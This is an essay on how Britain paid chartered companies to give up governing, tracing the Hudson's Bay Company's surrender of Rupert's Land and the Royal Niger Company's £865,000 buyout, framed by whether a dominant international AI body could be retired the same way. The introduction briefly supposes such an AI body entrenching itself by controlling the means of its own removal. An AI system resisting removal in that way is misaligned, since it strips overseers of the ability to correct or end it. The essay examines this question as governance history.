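# Paying chartered companies to give up government, from Rupert's Land (1870) to Southern Rhodesia (1923), and whether a dominant AI body could be retired the same way

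## What did chartered companies govern, and what could a government buy back from them?

Between 1869 and 1924, three British companies that ruled large territories gave up ruling them. The Hudson's Bay Company handed over a large part of what is now Canada, the Royal Niger Company handed over its lands along the Niger in what is now Nigeria, and the British South Africa Company handed over what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia. They were chartered companies, which means they held legal powers under a royal charter, in their case including the power to govern. All three came away with money, and with property or income that lasted for decades.

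When a body holds power over a territory or a technology and other people want it to give up that power, they can try to force it out or wait for it to fail. Can they also pay it to leave?

Proposals exist for putting the most capable AI systems under one international organisation, strong enough that no state or rival could easily override it. Nobody has built such a body, so any account of how it would behave is reasoning about proposals. Some people who worry about advanced AI fear that it would outlast the emergency that justified it, because it would control what others would need in order to remove it. So they look for powerful bodies that ended, especially without a war. The chartered companies had courts, police and soldiers, and their rule still ended, but they had a much stronger state above them, which an AI body might not.

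### The charter and the three companies

A royal charter is a document by which the monarch creates a corporation. According to the Privy Council Office's *Frequently Asked Questions on Royal Charters*, it gives an organisation its own legal personality and defines its purposes, constitution and powers. An organisation with legal personality can own property and go to court in its own name, and it continues to exist after its founders die. Before the nineteenth century, a charter was the main way to obtain legal personality in Britain, and universities, towns and guilds all held charters.

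Unlike other companies, the companies of empire had charters that also let them rule. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call the older ones "company-states", meaning for-profit trading firms with sovereign powers of war, peace and rule. Governments returned to the model in the late nineteenth century because it shifted the cost of empire to investors but, according to a review of the book in Connections, they would no longer share the full powers of war, rule and diplomacy. Of the three companies discussed here, one belongs to the older kind and two to the newer.

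On 2 May 1670, Charles II granted the Hudson's Bay Company's charter to his cousin Prince Rupert and seventeen other investors, who had already paid for an expedition to Hudson Bay. The charter gave them the lands around the waters inside Hudson Strait, though nobody in London knew how far inland those lands extended. The company later interpreted the grant as covering all the land that drains into Hudson Bay, more than a third of present-day Canada, which became known as Rupert's Land. The company made its money from furs. According to Canada's History's *The HBC Charter Comes Home*, the fur trade was the only part of the project that thrived in the first century and a half, and it depended on the goodwill and expertise of Indigenous partners. The charter placed only the Crown above the company, and the rent was just two elks and two black beavers, due whenever the monarch visited.

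The Royal Niger Company began as an ordinary business, the National African Company Limited. It traded on the lower Niger and the Benue, largely in palm produce. Its claim to rule rested on treaties in which local rulers had ceded powers of government, and Queen Victoria's charter of 10 July 1886 authorised the company to hold those powers. The London Gazette printed both the charter and a schedule of the treaties, nearly forty of them, all dated 1884. If a British Secretary of State objected to the company's treatment of the inhabitants or its dealings with foreign powers, the company had to do as he asked.

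The British South Africa Company received its charter on 29 October 1889, with the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes among its first directors. It came to rule Southern and Northern Rhodesia, and it expected to grow rich from minerals under a concession that Lobengula, king of the Matabele, had granted in 1888. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* (2022), a study of the company's last years in government, ranks it fifth by market value among London-traded companies working in sub-Saharan Africa, yet by 1910 the company had still paid no dividend. It answered to the Colonial Secretary in London and, locally, to the High Commissioner for South Africa.

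### A bundle of separate rights

Governing rights are the powers to make law, judge, tax and keep armed forces in a territory. A charter could combine them with rights to land, minerals and trade, which a private owner or merchant might also hold. The three companies held different combinations of these rights, which determined what a government could buy from each.

Chartered companies made laws and ran courts. The Hudson's Bay Company could make any "reasonable" laws for its colonies and forts that did not conflict with English law, and its governors and their councils could try civil and criminal cases against anyone who lived under the company. It did not have to account to the Crown for the fines. The British South Africa Company's 1889 charter, printed in The London Gazette, gave ministers more control. The company's ordinances needed the Secretary of State's approval, and its courts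 had to give careful regard to local law on land, inheritance and marriage. The Niger charter contained the same rule about local law.

Powers to tax varied more. The 1670 charter gave the Hudson's Bay Company no general power to tax, but the company could levy fines, and it kept half of any goods seized from traders who broke its monopoly. The Royal Niger Company could charge customs duties, but only to cover the expenses of government. With the Secretary of State's permission, those expenses could include money it had already spent on acquiring its treaties. In Southern Rhodesia, an 1894 settlement between the Crown and the British South Africa Company provided the power to tax by ordinance.

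On paper, the companies' charters differed most on armed force. Charles II allowed the Hudson's Bay Company to send warships and to make peace or war with any non-Christian people. Victoria's ministers allowed the British South Africa Company a police force to keep order. That careful wording did little to restrain a company operating a thousand miles inland. Four years after receiving its charter, the company raised a force, marched on Lobengula's capital with the help of Crown police, and destroyed his kingdom.

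Land caused the most trouble. The 1670 charter made the Hudson's Bay Company "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of Rupert's Land for ever. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *The Royal Charter for Incorporating the Hudson's Bay Company* notes that it did so with no regard for the sovereignty of the Indigenous peoples who lived there. The British South Africa Company had no comparable title to the land of Southern Rhodesia, though it believed it did. The Privy Council held in *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919) that the company's charter had given it the capacity to own and grant land but had not granted it any.

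The British South Africa Company's mineral rights were more secure, because they came from Lobengula's concession and the Crown had always recognised them as private property. The Hudson's Bay Company held its gold, silver and gems by direct royal grant. Its 1670 charter also gave it a trade monopoly and allowed it to seize English subjects who entered its territory without permission. Both African charters forbade any monopoly.

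Chartered companies never held sovereignty, so a government could not buy it back from them. The 1670 charter reserved the king's "sovereign dominion", and the judges in the Rhodesian case held that a chartered company conquers territory on behalf of the Crown. A government that "bought back" a territory acquired the company's right to govern it, usually some buildings and equipment, and as much of the land and minerals as the two sides could agree on. The company's retained rights were whatever it kept or received as part of the bargain. Where the company's title was doubtful, part of the money went towards settling that dispute.

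### The authorities above the companies

"The Crown" formally means the monarch, but in practice it means the ministers. Ministers granted charters under the royal prerogative, the powers the monarch holds without a vote in Parliament. The British South Africa charter shows how little say Parliament had. In July 1889, a notice in The London Gazette invited petitions for or against the proposed company by 23 August. Hansard records that three days after the deadline, Sir John Swinburne asked the government to wait until the Commons could debate a grant that covered the minerals of a country "larger than France". Baron Henry de Worms, the junior minister for the colonies, replied that the charter could not wait for the next session. He added that the company would have no power to govern anywhere until ministers approved.

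Parliament could still override any charter by passing an Act, and it had revised the Hudson's Bay charter as early as 1690. It also controlled public money, so a payment from British taxes needed its consent.

The Colonial Office supervised the companies day to day, though on the Niger the Foreign Office did so first. *In re Southern Rhodesia* records the reasoning behind the 1889 charter. Rhodes's group could have registered as an ordinary company without permission, and the Colonial Secretary thought ministers would then have had less control over it and might have been drawn into a war it had started. The government also wanted some control over the rush of white settlers and concession-hunters, preferably without administering the country itself, and a charter seemed to offer this at the company's expense.

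In 1914 the Crown asked the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, the highest court for Britain's colonies, who owned the unalienated land of Southern Rhodesia, meaning land not yet granted or sold to a private owner. The court mostly heard appeals, but the Crown could also refer questions to it directly. Four parties argued the case: the company, the settlers' elected representatives, the Crown, and the African inhabitants, whose lawyers were paid by sympathisers in Britain. In 1918 the court found that the company did not own the land. It also found that the company had spent its own money governing for the Crown, like an agent spending money on an employer's estate, and that if the Crown ended company rule, it would have to ensure that the company was repaid for its proper outlays.

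That second half means "paying a ruler to leave" may not describe all the money that changed hands in these cases. Some of it was an inducement, but some may have been a debt Britain owed anyway.

### Buyouts and other endings

A compensated buyout is an agreed end to a body's governing rights in return for money, property or future income. It can take any legal form. The Hudson's Bay Company surrendered its powers by deed, while in the Niger case the Crown revoked the charter but still paid.

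It could have revoked without paying, as far as the charter went. The closing clause of the 1886 document allowed revocation whenever it seemed "expedient", and did not mention compensation. The British South Africa Company had better protection. Under the terms in The London Gazette, the Crown could revoke its charter if the company had substantially failed to observe it, or was not advancing the interests it had promised to advance. The Hudson's Bay charter contained no revocation clause at all. The Privy Council Office's present understanding is that a monarch cannot revoke a charter at will, and that without the holder's consent an Act of Parliament may be the only way, apart from a rare court action for forfeiture. (The office also states that it knows of no charter revoked since the time of Charles II. It seems to have forgotten the Niger.)

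A charter that expires ends without anyone having to decide anything. The British South Africa Company's charter had no expiry date, although historians sometimes write that it expired in 1914. It gave the Crown the power, after twenty-five years and then every ten, to change or repeal the parts that dealt with "administrative and public matters". Company rule continued if ministers did not use this power. Using it also allowed them to take over the company's public buildings and works at a reasonable price.

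A company could also lose its government by running out of money, as the Dutch East India Company did in the 1790s. The Dutch state took over its possessions and debts. Finally, a government could end by conquest, as Lobengula's did in 1893. Nobody offered him compensation, and the judges of 1918 treated his defeat as ending whatever rights his people had held in the unalienated land.

These alternatives matter even where a buyout took place, because a company that could lose its powers without compensation was in a weak position to demand a high price.

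A chartered company had an advantage over a king in such a negotiation because it could stop governing and still exist. The two African charters more or less planned for this. The British South Africa Company had to report its public revenue separately from its commercial profits, and the Crown's power of periodic revision covered only the public side. The Royal Niger Company had been a trading firm before it was a government, and afterwards, in the words of *Europe and Africa*, it "reverted to its original position as a commercial enterprise". The companies had shareholders to receive the money and businesses in which to use it. Some also lost money on governing. Even the British South Africa Company's opponents in court accepted that its spending on administration in Southern Rhodesia had exceeded its revenue from the start.

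The Hudson's Bay Company continued under its 1670 charter, without the powers it had surrendered. By 1884 it had gone back to Queen Victoria to complain that the charter made it hold elections every November and that its shareholders could not vote by proxy.

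## How was the Hudson's Bay Company brought to surrender Rupert's Land?

By the 1860s the Hudson's Bay Company no longer wanted to govern the part of Rupert's Land where settlers lived. In August 1863 its directors resolved that the Crown should take over the courts and the administration at Red River (the colony around present-day Winnipeg) and in the south-west of the territory. They put no price on those powers but expected payment for the land, and the company, the Colonial Office and Canada spent almost six years arguing over how much.

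The company had good reason to value its land above its powers. In 1857 the law officers, the British government's legal advisers, had told ministers that the Crown could no longer fairly dispute the general validity of the charter, and that the company's ownership of the land should stand. But they also advised that the company could not legally insist on governing, taxing, or keeping justice and trade to itself, except where such rights followed from owning the land. Sir Edmund Head, the company's governor, used this to the company's advantage. He argued that a government with no clear power to tax had little authority over anyone except its own employees, and so had little responsibility for anyone else.

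### The refloating of 1863

The men who bought the company in 1863 were thinking about railways. Edward Watkin, a railway promoter, wanted to run a telegraph line and eventually a railway to the Pacific, and the company's territory lay across the route. When Watkin and his allies appealed to the good of the empire, the governor at the time, Berens, asked why they did not buy the company out if they were so patriotic, so they bought it.

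The International Financial Society, a new London investment bank, paid £1.5 million for the company. The stock had a face value of £500,000, so the old shareholders received £300 for every £100 share. The society then raised the face value to £2 million and sold the stock to the public. Canadian negotiators later wrote that this had happened "by some process which we are unable to describe".

*Financializing a Junk Charter?* (Tough, 2018), a draft conference paper, compares two published accounts of who profited. E. E. Rich, the company's historian, put the society's gain at half a million pounds. Philip Cottrell, working from the society's records, put it at about £121,000, because other promoters took a share and £200,000 went to the company for a road and a telegraph line.

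On either account, the new shareholders had paid the higher price, and they had paid it for farmland. The prospectus promised to develop the territory "in accordance with the industrial spirit of the age". According to Tough, these investors hoped to get about £5 million for it. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Rupert's Land* reports that the company thought it might be worth as much as $40 million, or about £8 million. The United States had bought Alaska in 1867 for $7.2 million. But from 1864 onwards, the most the company requested in writing from Britain or Canada was £1 million plus land, so the larger figures were probably investors' hopes rather than prices anyone quoted.

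Those hopes still limited what the Committee could accept. In October 1868 Lord Kimberley, who had succeeded Head as governor, warned ministers that shareholders would seriously oppose any bargain that did not include hard cash.

The same shareholders would not pay to make the land valuable. In 1866 the company asked them whether it should begin colonising the southern part of the territory itself. The Committee advised against it, and the shareholders rejected the proposal by 53,942 shares to 5,308. Settlement needed courts, surveys and roads, and the Colonial Office would not fund a Crown colony to provide them. The shareholders wanted settlement to raise land values, but they wanted somebody else to govern the territory.

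### Offers and counter-offers

In November 1863 Head made the first proposal under the new ownership, which was that the company and the Crown divide the southern territory between them. The Duke of Newcastle, then Colonial Secretary, refused. He replied that a new colony has almost nobody to tax, so it depends on selling land to pay for its government. He added that settlers would resent a private company holding half the land, and that the company might gain more by obstructing settlement than by helping it.

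The two sides then exchanged proposals for years.

| Date | Proposed by | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| November 1863 | Company | Keep half the land in the south, a third of the revenue from gold and silver mines, and 5,000 acres around each post |
| March 1864 | Newcastle | Up to £250,000 over fifty years, from land sales and gold revenue |
| 1864 | Company | £1 million from land and mines, later changed to £1 million in cash, with large reserves of land in both versions |
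| May 1868 | Company | Up to £1 million from land and mines, 6,000 acres around most posts, and a tenth of the land |
| December 1868 | The Duke of Buckingham, Colonial Secretary | Up to £1 million from a quarter of land and mining revenue, smaller reserves around posts, and five lots in each township |
| February 1869 | Canadian delegates | No more than £106,431 |
| March 1869 | Lord Granville, Colonial Secretary | £300,000 in cash, up to 50,000 acres around posts, and a twentieth of the land opened for settlement in the Fertile Belt |

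Most of these plans paid the company out of future revenue. That suited ministers, because nobody in London would have to raise any money, but it left the shareholders with the risk. Newcastle's offer included a shilling for every acre the government sold, up to £150,000. The company would have received the full sum only if the government sold 3 million acres of remote prairie within fifty years, when the payments would end.

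Land caused almost as much trouble as money. In 1868 the company wanted to choose a block of 5,000 acres anywhere it liked each time the government disposed of 50,000. Buckingham's officials saw that if the government granted land for a mine in the Rockies or a fishing station on Hudson Bay, the company could take its share in the best farming country and wait for its neighbours' work to raise the price.

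### Canada tries to take over first

Canada hoped to avoid most of this bargaining. Four provinces had formed the Dominion of Canada in July 1867, under a British Act that allowed the Queen to add Rupert's Land if the Canadian Parliament asked for it. Parliament asked that December. It proposed that Canada start governing the territory at once, and promised that the courts, which would by then be Canadian, would protect the company's legal rights.

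Sir John A. Macdonald, the prime minister, spoke frankly in Parliament about Canada's advantage. He asked what the company's title would be worth once people knew that the country belonged to Canada. He said the company would lose its fur monopoly and its stock would fall, and he expected it to agree to any reasonable arrangement.

In January 1868, Head sent ministers a protest with a report of that speech. Once Canada controlled the territory, he wrote, it could use taxes and legislation to force any terms it liked on the company. The company could sue, but it would be at the mercy of the other party to the case. Its 1,700 or so shareholders could rely only on the honesty and restraint of the Canadian Parliament. He asked for an agreement on compensation before the transfer, or at least a binding legal definition of the company's property.

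This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because nobody can hold one side to its promise once power has shifted. Canada may have meant its promise to respect legal rights. But it denied that the company had most of the rights in question, and after the transfer the company could not have forced Canada to pay.

British ministers sided with the company on the order of events. Their lawyers had advised that the government of Rupert's Land could not pass to Canada under the existing charter without another Act of Parliament. The Rupert's Land Act, which became law on 31 July 1868, allowed the company to surrender its land and powers to the Queen on terms that both accepted. The Queen could not accept the surrender until the Canadian Parliament had adopted the terms for admitting the territory to Canada. After accepting it, she had one month to make the territory part of Canada,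 or the surrender would be void. The Act left open whether the charter was valid by referring to rights granted "or purported to be granted" by it, so Canada could go on denying that those rights existed.

So nobody could dispossess the company under the Act without its agreement. Canadian ministers complained that London had not consulted them and, correctly, that the Act had reversed the procedure they had expected. They now had to negotiate with a company whose title they had refused to recognise, and they could not expect Britain to pay, because the Act barred any charge for the surrender on the Consolidated Fund, the British government's main account.

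The Canadian Encyclopedia notes that the British government also would not allow a sale to the United States, although an American buyer might have paid more than Canada could. That left Canada as the only likely buyer.

Two Canadian ministers, Sir George-Étienne Cartier and William McDougall, sailed for London in October 1868 to buy Rupert's Land. While they were there, Canada began building a road across it. Locusts had destroyed the crops at Red River, and Canada had voted $20,000 for a road towards Lake of the Woods so that hungry settlers could work in exchange for provisions. The company called this a trespass, though it did not object to the road itself and said it would gladly give permission if asked. The delegates refused to ask, replying that Canada had never recognised the company as anything more than a squatter in that part of the country.

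### How Canada arrived at £106,431

In January 1869 the company's next governor, Sir Stafford Northcote, turned down Buckingham's plan and suggested instead that Canada buy the territory outright, with cash or bonds. He did not name a sum.

Cartier and McDougall answered on 9 February with a long letter to the Colonial Office. They began by disputing that there was much to buy. The charter of 1670 had excluded any land that subjects of another Christian ruler already possessed. They said France had held the region at the time, and French traders had worked the fertile country around Lake Winnipeg until Britain acquired Canada in 1763. The company had set up posts there only years later. If so, the charter covered only the cold lands near Hudson Bay, where governing would always cost more than it brought in.

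Head had already answered this argument for the company. He said that British governments had recognised its title in various ways for generations, and that if Canada really believed the French theory, it could take the matter to a proper court.

The delegates preferred to compare the company to a rich and stubborn trespasser, whom a landowner might pay to leave because a lawsuit would cost more. They asked, "What is it worth to have this obstruction quietly removed?" and added that this was a question for the British government, which could remove it by law.

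They estimated the territory's value anyway. Newcastle had offered at most £250,000, which they treated as an annuity of £5,000 a year for fifty years, worth about £91,000 as a single payment at 5 per cent interest. Their highest estimate, £106,431, came from the sale of 1863. The buyers had paid £1.5 million for the whole company, and the company valued everything it owned apart from the territory at £1,393,569, so the territory must have cost the buyers the difference.

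The shareholders could not accept this because they had bought stock in a company refloated at £2 million. By the same subtraction, anyone who paid face value had in effect paid for the territory at a valuation of £606,431. The half-million pounds between the two figures was the increase of 1863, which Canada saw no reason to reimburse.

The delegates also pointed out that the market now valued all the company's stock at only £1.35 million, which was less than the estimate for its other assets. Investors apparently thought the territory was worth less than nothing. (That is only true if the estimate was sound. It dated from the year in which the promoters were selling the stock, and they had every reason to make it generous.)

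The delegates doubted that the company would accept any sum Canada considered reasonable. They asked Britain either to act on the Canadian Parliament's original request or to hand over immediately all land the charter had not validly granted. Northcote replied that a transfer without defined boundaries would leave two governments claiming the same places. He offered instead to help set up a Crown colony, and said the company might pay the cost if it kept its land.

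### Granville's terms

Lord Granville, who had become Colonial Secretary in December, told both sides in February that the matter was between the buyer and the seller. He said he could pass on messages and remove difficulties but did not think he could usefully suggest terms, though he did suggest them two weeks later.

His reason was partly that the situation embarrassed Britain. The company had supposedly governed the region for two centuries, but in the opening of his letter, which the bookseller Attic Books reproduces, he complains of inhabited British territory "without a recognized government capable of enforcing the law".

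On 9 March 1869, Sir Frederic Rogers, the senior official at the Colonial Office, sent the twelve terms to Northcote in a signed letter, and the Canadians received a copy. *Hudson's Bay Company*, a pamphlet, printed the letter that year. Granville wrote that an impartial proposal could hardly avoid being unacceptable to both parties, but he hoped that each might still find that it got what it needed.

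Canada was to pay £300,000 when it received the territory. The company would keep its posts, with surrounding blocks of land totalling no more than 50,000 acres. For the next fifty years, it could claim one-twentieth of the land in any township or district laid out for settlement in the Fertile Belt. This was the country between the United States border and the North Saskatchewan River, from the Rocky Mountains to Lake Winnipeg and Lake of the Woods. The company could continue to trade, and Canada could not impose special taxes on it. Canada would also confirm the land titles the company had already granted. The London Gazette printed the full terms in 1870.

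These terms combined the two kinds of payment the parties had argued about. The shareholders got some cash immediately, though less than a third of what the Committee had wanted. They also got a stake in settlement, but as land rather than a share of the government's receipts, so Canada did not have to pay them anything more as settlers arrived. The company would draw lots for its blocks of land, which addressed the fear that it would pick out the best farms. The land eventually brought in far more than the cash.

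Tough recounts that if either side refused, Granville intended to ask the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council to decide what rights the Crown and the company had. Both sides had reason to fear its decision.

The company had often said that it would welcome such a ruling, and Head had called the Judicial Committee the only proper tribunal. The law officers' opinion of 1857 was encouraging, but it dealt with the charter's general validity and did not settle where the company's land ended. If the judges accepted even part of the French argument, the company might keep the shores of Hudson Bay and lose the prairie, which was why the shareholders of 1863 had bought their stock. A long case would also have left them holding stock that already stood about a third below its face value. The risk of losing was real, as the British South Africa Company found when the same court later rejected its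 claim to land.

Canada's position was weaker than it claimed. British governments had been inviting Canada to test the charter in court since the 1850s, and it had always declined. A ruling for the company would have destroyed Canada's best argument for a low price. Even a victory would have taken time, and Canadian ministers believed they had little. In December 1867 they had warned London that American settlement was advancing and that Washington openly meant to acquire territory by purchase or otherwise.

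An outside option is what a party can expect if no bargain is reached. Before March 1869, the company could hope that delay would bring a higher offer, and Canada could hope that London would lose patience and hand over the territory. Granville then gave both sides the same outside option, a lawsuit. The timing suggests that this mattered, since talks that had looked close to collapse in February produced an agreement within weeks. Shareholders also faced pressure from *The Times*, which told them on 17 March that they would probably never see such favourable terms again.

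The Committee still tried to improve Granville's terms. It asked for a tenth of the land instead of a twentieth, freedom from export duties on furs, and arbitration of future disputes. It also wanted Canada to take over its payments to the Anglican bishop. Cartier and McDougall answered that they would recommend Granville's proposal as it stood or not at all, but they conceded some details in two memoranda at the end of March. The concession most useful to the company let it wait up to ten years after the government laid out a township before claiming its share, though it could then claim only from land that remained unsold. Canada would also take responsibility for Indigenous claims to compensation, freeing the company from them.

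### From the vote to the transfer

The shareholders met on 24 March and put off their decision for a fortnight, and the delegates went home without waiting for it. On 9 April the shareholders agreed to surrender the territory if Canada accepted the terms within six months. Hansard records the minister William Monsell explaining the bargain to the Commons four days later.

One shareholder, W. H. Stewart, protested that the chairman had refused to put his amendment to the meeting and had taken the vote by a show of hands, although members had demanded a ballot. Stewart wanted at least £500,000, which he said was half the territory's valuation. The Committee made him no concessions, and the sale went ahead.

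The debates of the Canadian House of Commons show that Cartier moved the resolutions on 28 May. Both houses had adopted them by the end of the month.

Canada then borrowed the £300,000 it needed to buy the territory. Britain guaranteed the loan, as ministers had led Canada to expect in 1865. The debt was Canada's, but lenders could turn to the British government if Canada failed to pay, which would normally make borrowing cheaper. The Rupert's Land Act had not authorised such a guarantee, so the British Parliament passed a separate Act in August 1869. Canada had six months from the Queen's acceptance of the surrender to pay the money, with interest at 5 per cent, into the company's account at the Bank of England.

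The company sealed the Deed of Surrender on 19 November 1869, returning its governing rights and land to the Crown, except for what the bargain let it keep. But people at Red River had begun to resist the transfer to Canada, which delayed it, and the Queen did not accept the surrender until 22 June 1870.

Once the Queen had accepted the surrender, the one-month limit applied. The UK Privy Council's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory Order* followed the next day. It made Rupert's Land part of Canada from 15 July 1870, along with the North-Western Territory, the country beyond it where the company also had posts.

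The legal form of this order addressed Head's worry about Canadian promises. Under the Act that created the Dominion, the order's terms had the same force as an Act of the British Parliament, which a Canadian Parliament could not simply repeal in 1870. Canada now governed the territory, but under an order that listed the company's land, freedom to trade and protection from special taxes.

The order also preserved a late improvement in the company's terms. The memorandum of March 1869 had allowed it ten acres around Upper Fort Garry, its headquarters at Red River. By July, the ten acres had become five hundred, including the town of Winnipeg, in a draft of the surrender that the Governor-General approved.

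## Why did Britain pay the Royal Niger Company £865,000 when it revoked the charter?

The Royal Niger Company wanted to keep governing, unlike the Hudson's Bay Company, which had wanted to stop and mostly argued about the price. Hansard's *Second Reading* reports that Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), told the Commons in July 1899 that the company had never asked for any change and that the government was buying it up "against their will".

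The charter allowed the Crown to revoke it without paying, so Hicks Beach had to explain to Parliament why Britain should pay the company anything, and why the sum should be £865,000.

*Europe and Africa* relates that Britain and France settled their quarrels over African territory in treaties of June 1898 and March 1899. On 15 June 1899 Lord Salisbury, who was both Prime Minister and Foreign Secretary, told the Treasury that the government wished to relieve the company of its political powers. By 30 June ministers had an agreement with Sir George Goldie, the company's governor, but the bargaining had taken much longer than those two weeks. Hicks Beach spoke of long negotiations with Goldie, and one of his critics dated their start to 1897.

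### France and the frontier

Hicks Beach, introducing the payment on 3 July, gave rivalry with France as the main reason for ending company rule. French and British expeditions had been competing for territory around the middle Niger, and he thought relations had been more strained than the public realised. He said the company's officers were able men but naturally thought first of its trade. If London had let them deal with the French as they chose, he said, the result might have been "a great and terrible war".

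London raised a West African Frontier Force under its own officers and sent it to guard the Royal Niger Company's borders. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach called the result a "kind of dual administration", in which the government's soldiers dealt with the French while the company dealt with the Africans in the same territory. He considered this wasteful and likely to cause friction. Britain also had two other administrations nearby, the colony of Lagos under the Colonial Office and the Niger Coast Protectorate under the Foreign Office, and the three had not worked well together.

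MPs disagreed about whether the company had caused the trouble with France. T. P. O'Connor, an Irish nationalist who sat for Liverpool, said the company had brought two great nations to the brink of war in defence of its profits. Hicks Beach replied that it had only defended its rights. Thomas Hedderwick, a Scottish MP, blamed the French but doubted they would have pushed as far against officers of the Crown as they had against a company of traders. All three views led to revoking the charter, because Britain would have to fight any war that began on the Niger and did not fully control the company, which was the most likely to start one.

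### The monopoly

The charter's fourteenth clause denied the company authority to create a trade monopoly. In the Berlin Act of 1885, Britain had also promised the other European powers free navigation on the Niger. John Dillon, an Irish nationalist and the payment's most persistent critic, read the company's customs accounts to the Commons to show what had happened since. His figures appear in Hansard.

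| Payments to the company's government | Company, 1887 | Other traders, 1887 | Company, 1897 | Other traders, 1897 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import duties | £33,000 | £998 | £47,641 | £232 |
| Export duties | £15,446 | £1,335 | £45,330 | nothing |
| Licences | £620 | £660 | £445 | nothing |

Other traders were already few in 1887. Ten years later they had almost vanished, and nobody except the company was exporting anything.

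The company managed this with the powers of a government. It required customs certificates, charged for licences to trade, and decided where vessels could stop to trade or take on fuel. It also bought a strip of land along many miles of the river bank, so a competitor had few places to build a station without its permission. Because the company collected the duties itself, a Liverpool merchant who imported cloth had to pay his competitor, while the company's duty on its own cloth only moved from its trading account to its administrative account.

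In some of the company's treaties, chiefs went further and promised to deal with strangers only through the company. Hicks Beach said he had been told that such treaties dated from before the charter. Henry Labouchere, the radical member for Northampton, checked the papers and found twenty-five signed since 1886, as well as others with a similar clause signed between 1890 and 1892.

The law officers had advised the Foreign Office that the charter permitted everything the company had done. Hicks Beach accepted this advice and blamed "a mistake in the original wording of the charter". Salisbury's letter to the Treasury also described the company as acting strictly within its rights, but listed among its reasons for ending company rule the monopoly and the hardship to African traders that had led to a rising at Brass.

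The company's supporters had one good point. Thomas Buchanan, a Liberal, said that much of the outcry came from merchants who wanted to sell spirits, which the company taxed heavily and banned in the north. In 1898 the company's territories imported 176,068 gallons of spirits, while Lagos imported 1,366,794. The tax and the ban might account for some of the missing importers, but they do not explain why other traders had stopped exporting palm oil.

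### What the £865,000 was for

Hicks Beach divided the payment into four parts. The government was paying partly for things it would use and partly to reimburse the company for money it had already spent.

| Amount | Purpose | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| £300,000 | Redeeming the territory's debt of £250,000 | About £140,000 to the company, about £160,000 to private holders |
| £300,000 | Past spending on administration and development | The company |
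| £150,000 | Land, mineral rights and disruption of business | The company |
| £115,000 | Buildings, vessels, stores and other plant | The company |

The debt arose from the company's heavy spending before the charter on buying out French traders, acquiring treaties and keeping order on the river. The government agreed that the territory's customs revenue should repay this, up to £12,500 a year, and later let the company convert the annual charge into £250,000 of stock paying 5 per cent. According to Hansard, the Crown Agents, who handled business in London for the colonies, verified the spending and stopped counting when they reached £250,000, although the company claimed to have spent much more.

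In 1889 the company gave its shareholders £133,000 of the territory's £250,000 stock, at the rate of £30 for every £100 they held, and kept the remaining £117,000. Nobody lent the territory the £250,000 in cash. Labouchere called the distribution a bonus, but Hicks Beach insisted it repaid shareholders for money already spent on their behalf.

The stock was not due for repayment until 1938, but the territory could redeem it early at a premium of 20 per cent, which raised the cost of redeeming £250,000 of stock to £300,000. Redeeming it was reasonable for a government that could borrow at less than about 4 per cent, as Britain easily could, because the alternative was paying 5 per cent for another thirty-nine years. But the stock had recently been selling at face value. Dillon asked whether anyone had tried to buy it at that price before the announcement, and Hicks Beach did not answer him.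 The premium on the company's own holding was worth about £23,000.

If those holdings had not changed, then, the company itself received about £705,000 of the £865,000. Its entire paid-up capital was £493,680.

The second £300,000 covered what Hicks Beach called "unexhausted improvements", a farming term for work such as drainage or fertilising that a departing tenant could claim for because the next tenant would benefit. He explained in Hansard that the company had spent its trading profits, on top of customs revenue, on governing and developing the territory, and would now never see the benefit. The sum included interest at about 2 per cent. Sydney Buxton, a Liberal who had examined the papers, calculated that the company's spending on government exceeded its revenue from government by an average of £24,000 a year. Over twelve years that comes to £288,000, so the government was refunding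 roughly all of the accumulated deficit.

The £150,000 was the hardest part to check, because Hicks Beach never divided it between land, minerals and disruption. He estimated the land at 320,000 acres, in a strip up to 2,000 yards wide along the river, and called it perhaps the only really suitable ground for trading stations and plantations. Labouchere maintained that the company had only a right to buy much of it before anyone else. Buxton tried to value the company's rights by what it had paid for them. Hicks Beach had said that the company bought them out of its trading profits, but in twelve years it had kept only £70,000 of those profits after paying dividends. Buxton argued that the company could hardly have spent more than that and was now receiving more than twice as much. Land beside the only highway into a country can rise in value, but the company had helped to raise the value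 of this land by keeping other people off it.

The plant included barracks, a gaol, a court-house, a slipway, a steamer and weapons. In its 1898 balance sheet, the company valued all its buildings, land and vessels in Africa at £113,282, yet the government was paying £115,000 for only some of them. Hicks Beach, the Chancellor, answered that the £115,000 also covered military stores, and that the company had written down its property too severely, treating steamers that were still running as almost worthless. Critics found it incredible that a company would undervalue what it was about to sell. Thomas Gibson Bowles, a Conservative, noticed that it had written off 18 per cent in 1894, before anybody was discussing a sale, but only 12 per cent in the latest accounts. This makes Hicks Beach's explanation less convincing, though it does not prove that £115,000 was too much, since replacements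 would have had to come from England.

### Half the mineral royalties for 99 years

The government also undertook to charge a royalty, a share of the value of minerals extracted, in a large part of Northern Nigeria and to give the company half the proceeds for ninety-nine years. The area lay between the Niger on the west and a line from Yola to Zinder on the east.

Goldie had at one point valued the mineral rights at £1 million. Hicks Beach thought this unreasonable for a largely unexplored country, and no mining expert could settle the question. A royalty meant that they did not have to agree on a value, because Britain would pay more only if there were mineral proceeds to share with the company. The royalty eventually became valuable because of tin.

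The boundaries were also a compromise. The company claimed mining rights over a much bigger area, under treaties with the Muslim states of Sokoto and Gandu, but would receive no royalties from most of it. In exchange, it would receive royalties from some land where it had no mining rights, as Hicks Beach admitted under questioning.

Dillon objected that Parliament was paying twice, first with part of the £150,000 and then with a royalty that nobody could estimate. Several members also disliked committing future governments to a particular mining tax until 1998. Eighty-nine MPs voted for Dillon's clause to transfer all the company's lands and mineral rights to the Crown, the most support he received in any division on the bill.

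The wording soon gave the company more than ministers had intended. The Law Officers' *Rights of the Government and the Royal Niger Company as regards minerals* (1902) says Goldie had worried that the government might sell mining concessions for cash and leave no royalty to share. To reassure him, the Treasury wrote on 1 July 1899 that "royalty" would cover any profit the government made from the working of minerals, including sales and licences. Three years later the Colonial Office wanted to tax mining profits and charge for prospecting licences without sharing the money. The law officers replied that the company was entitled to half the licence fees and to a share of any profits tax that reduced what the royalty could yield. They also said the government could not deduct what it spent on protecting the mines.

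### Had the company earned it?

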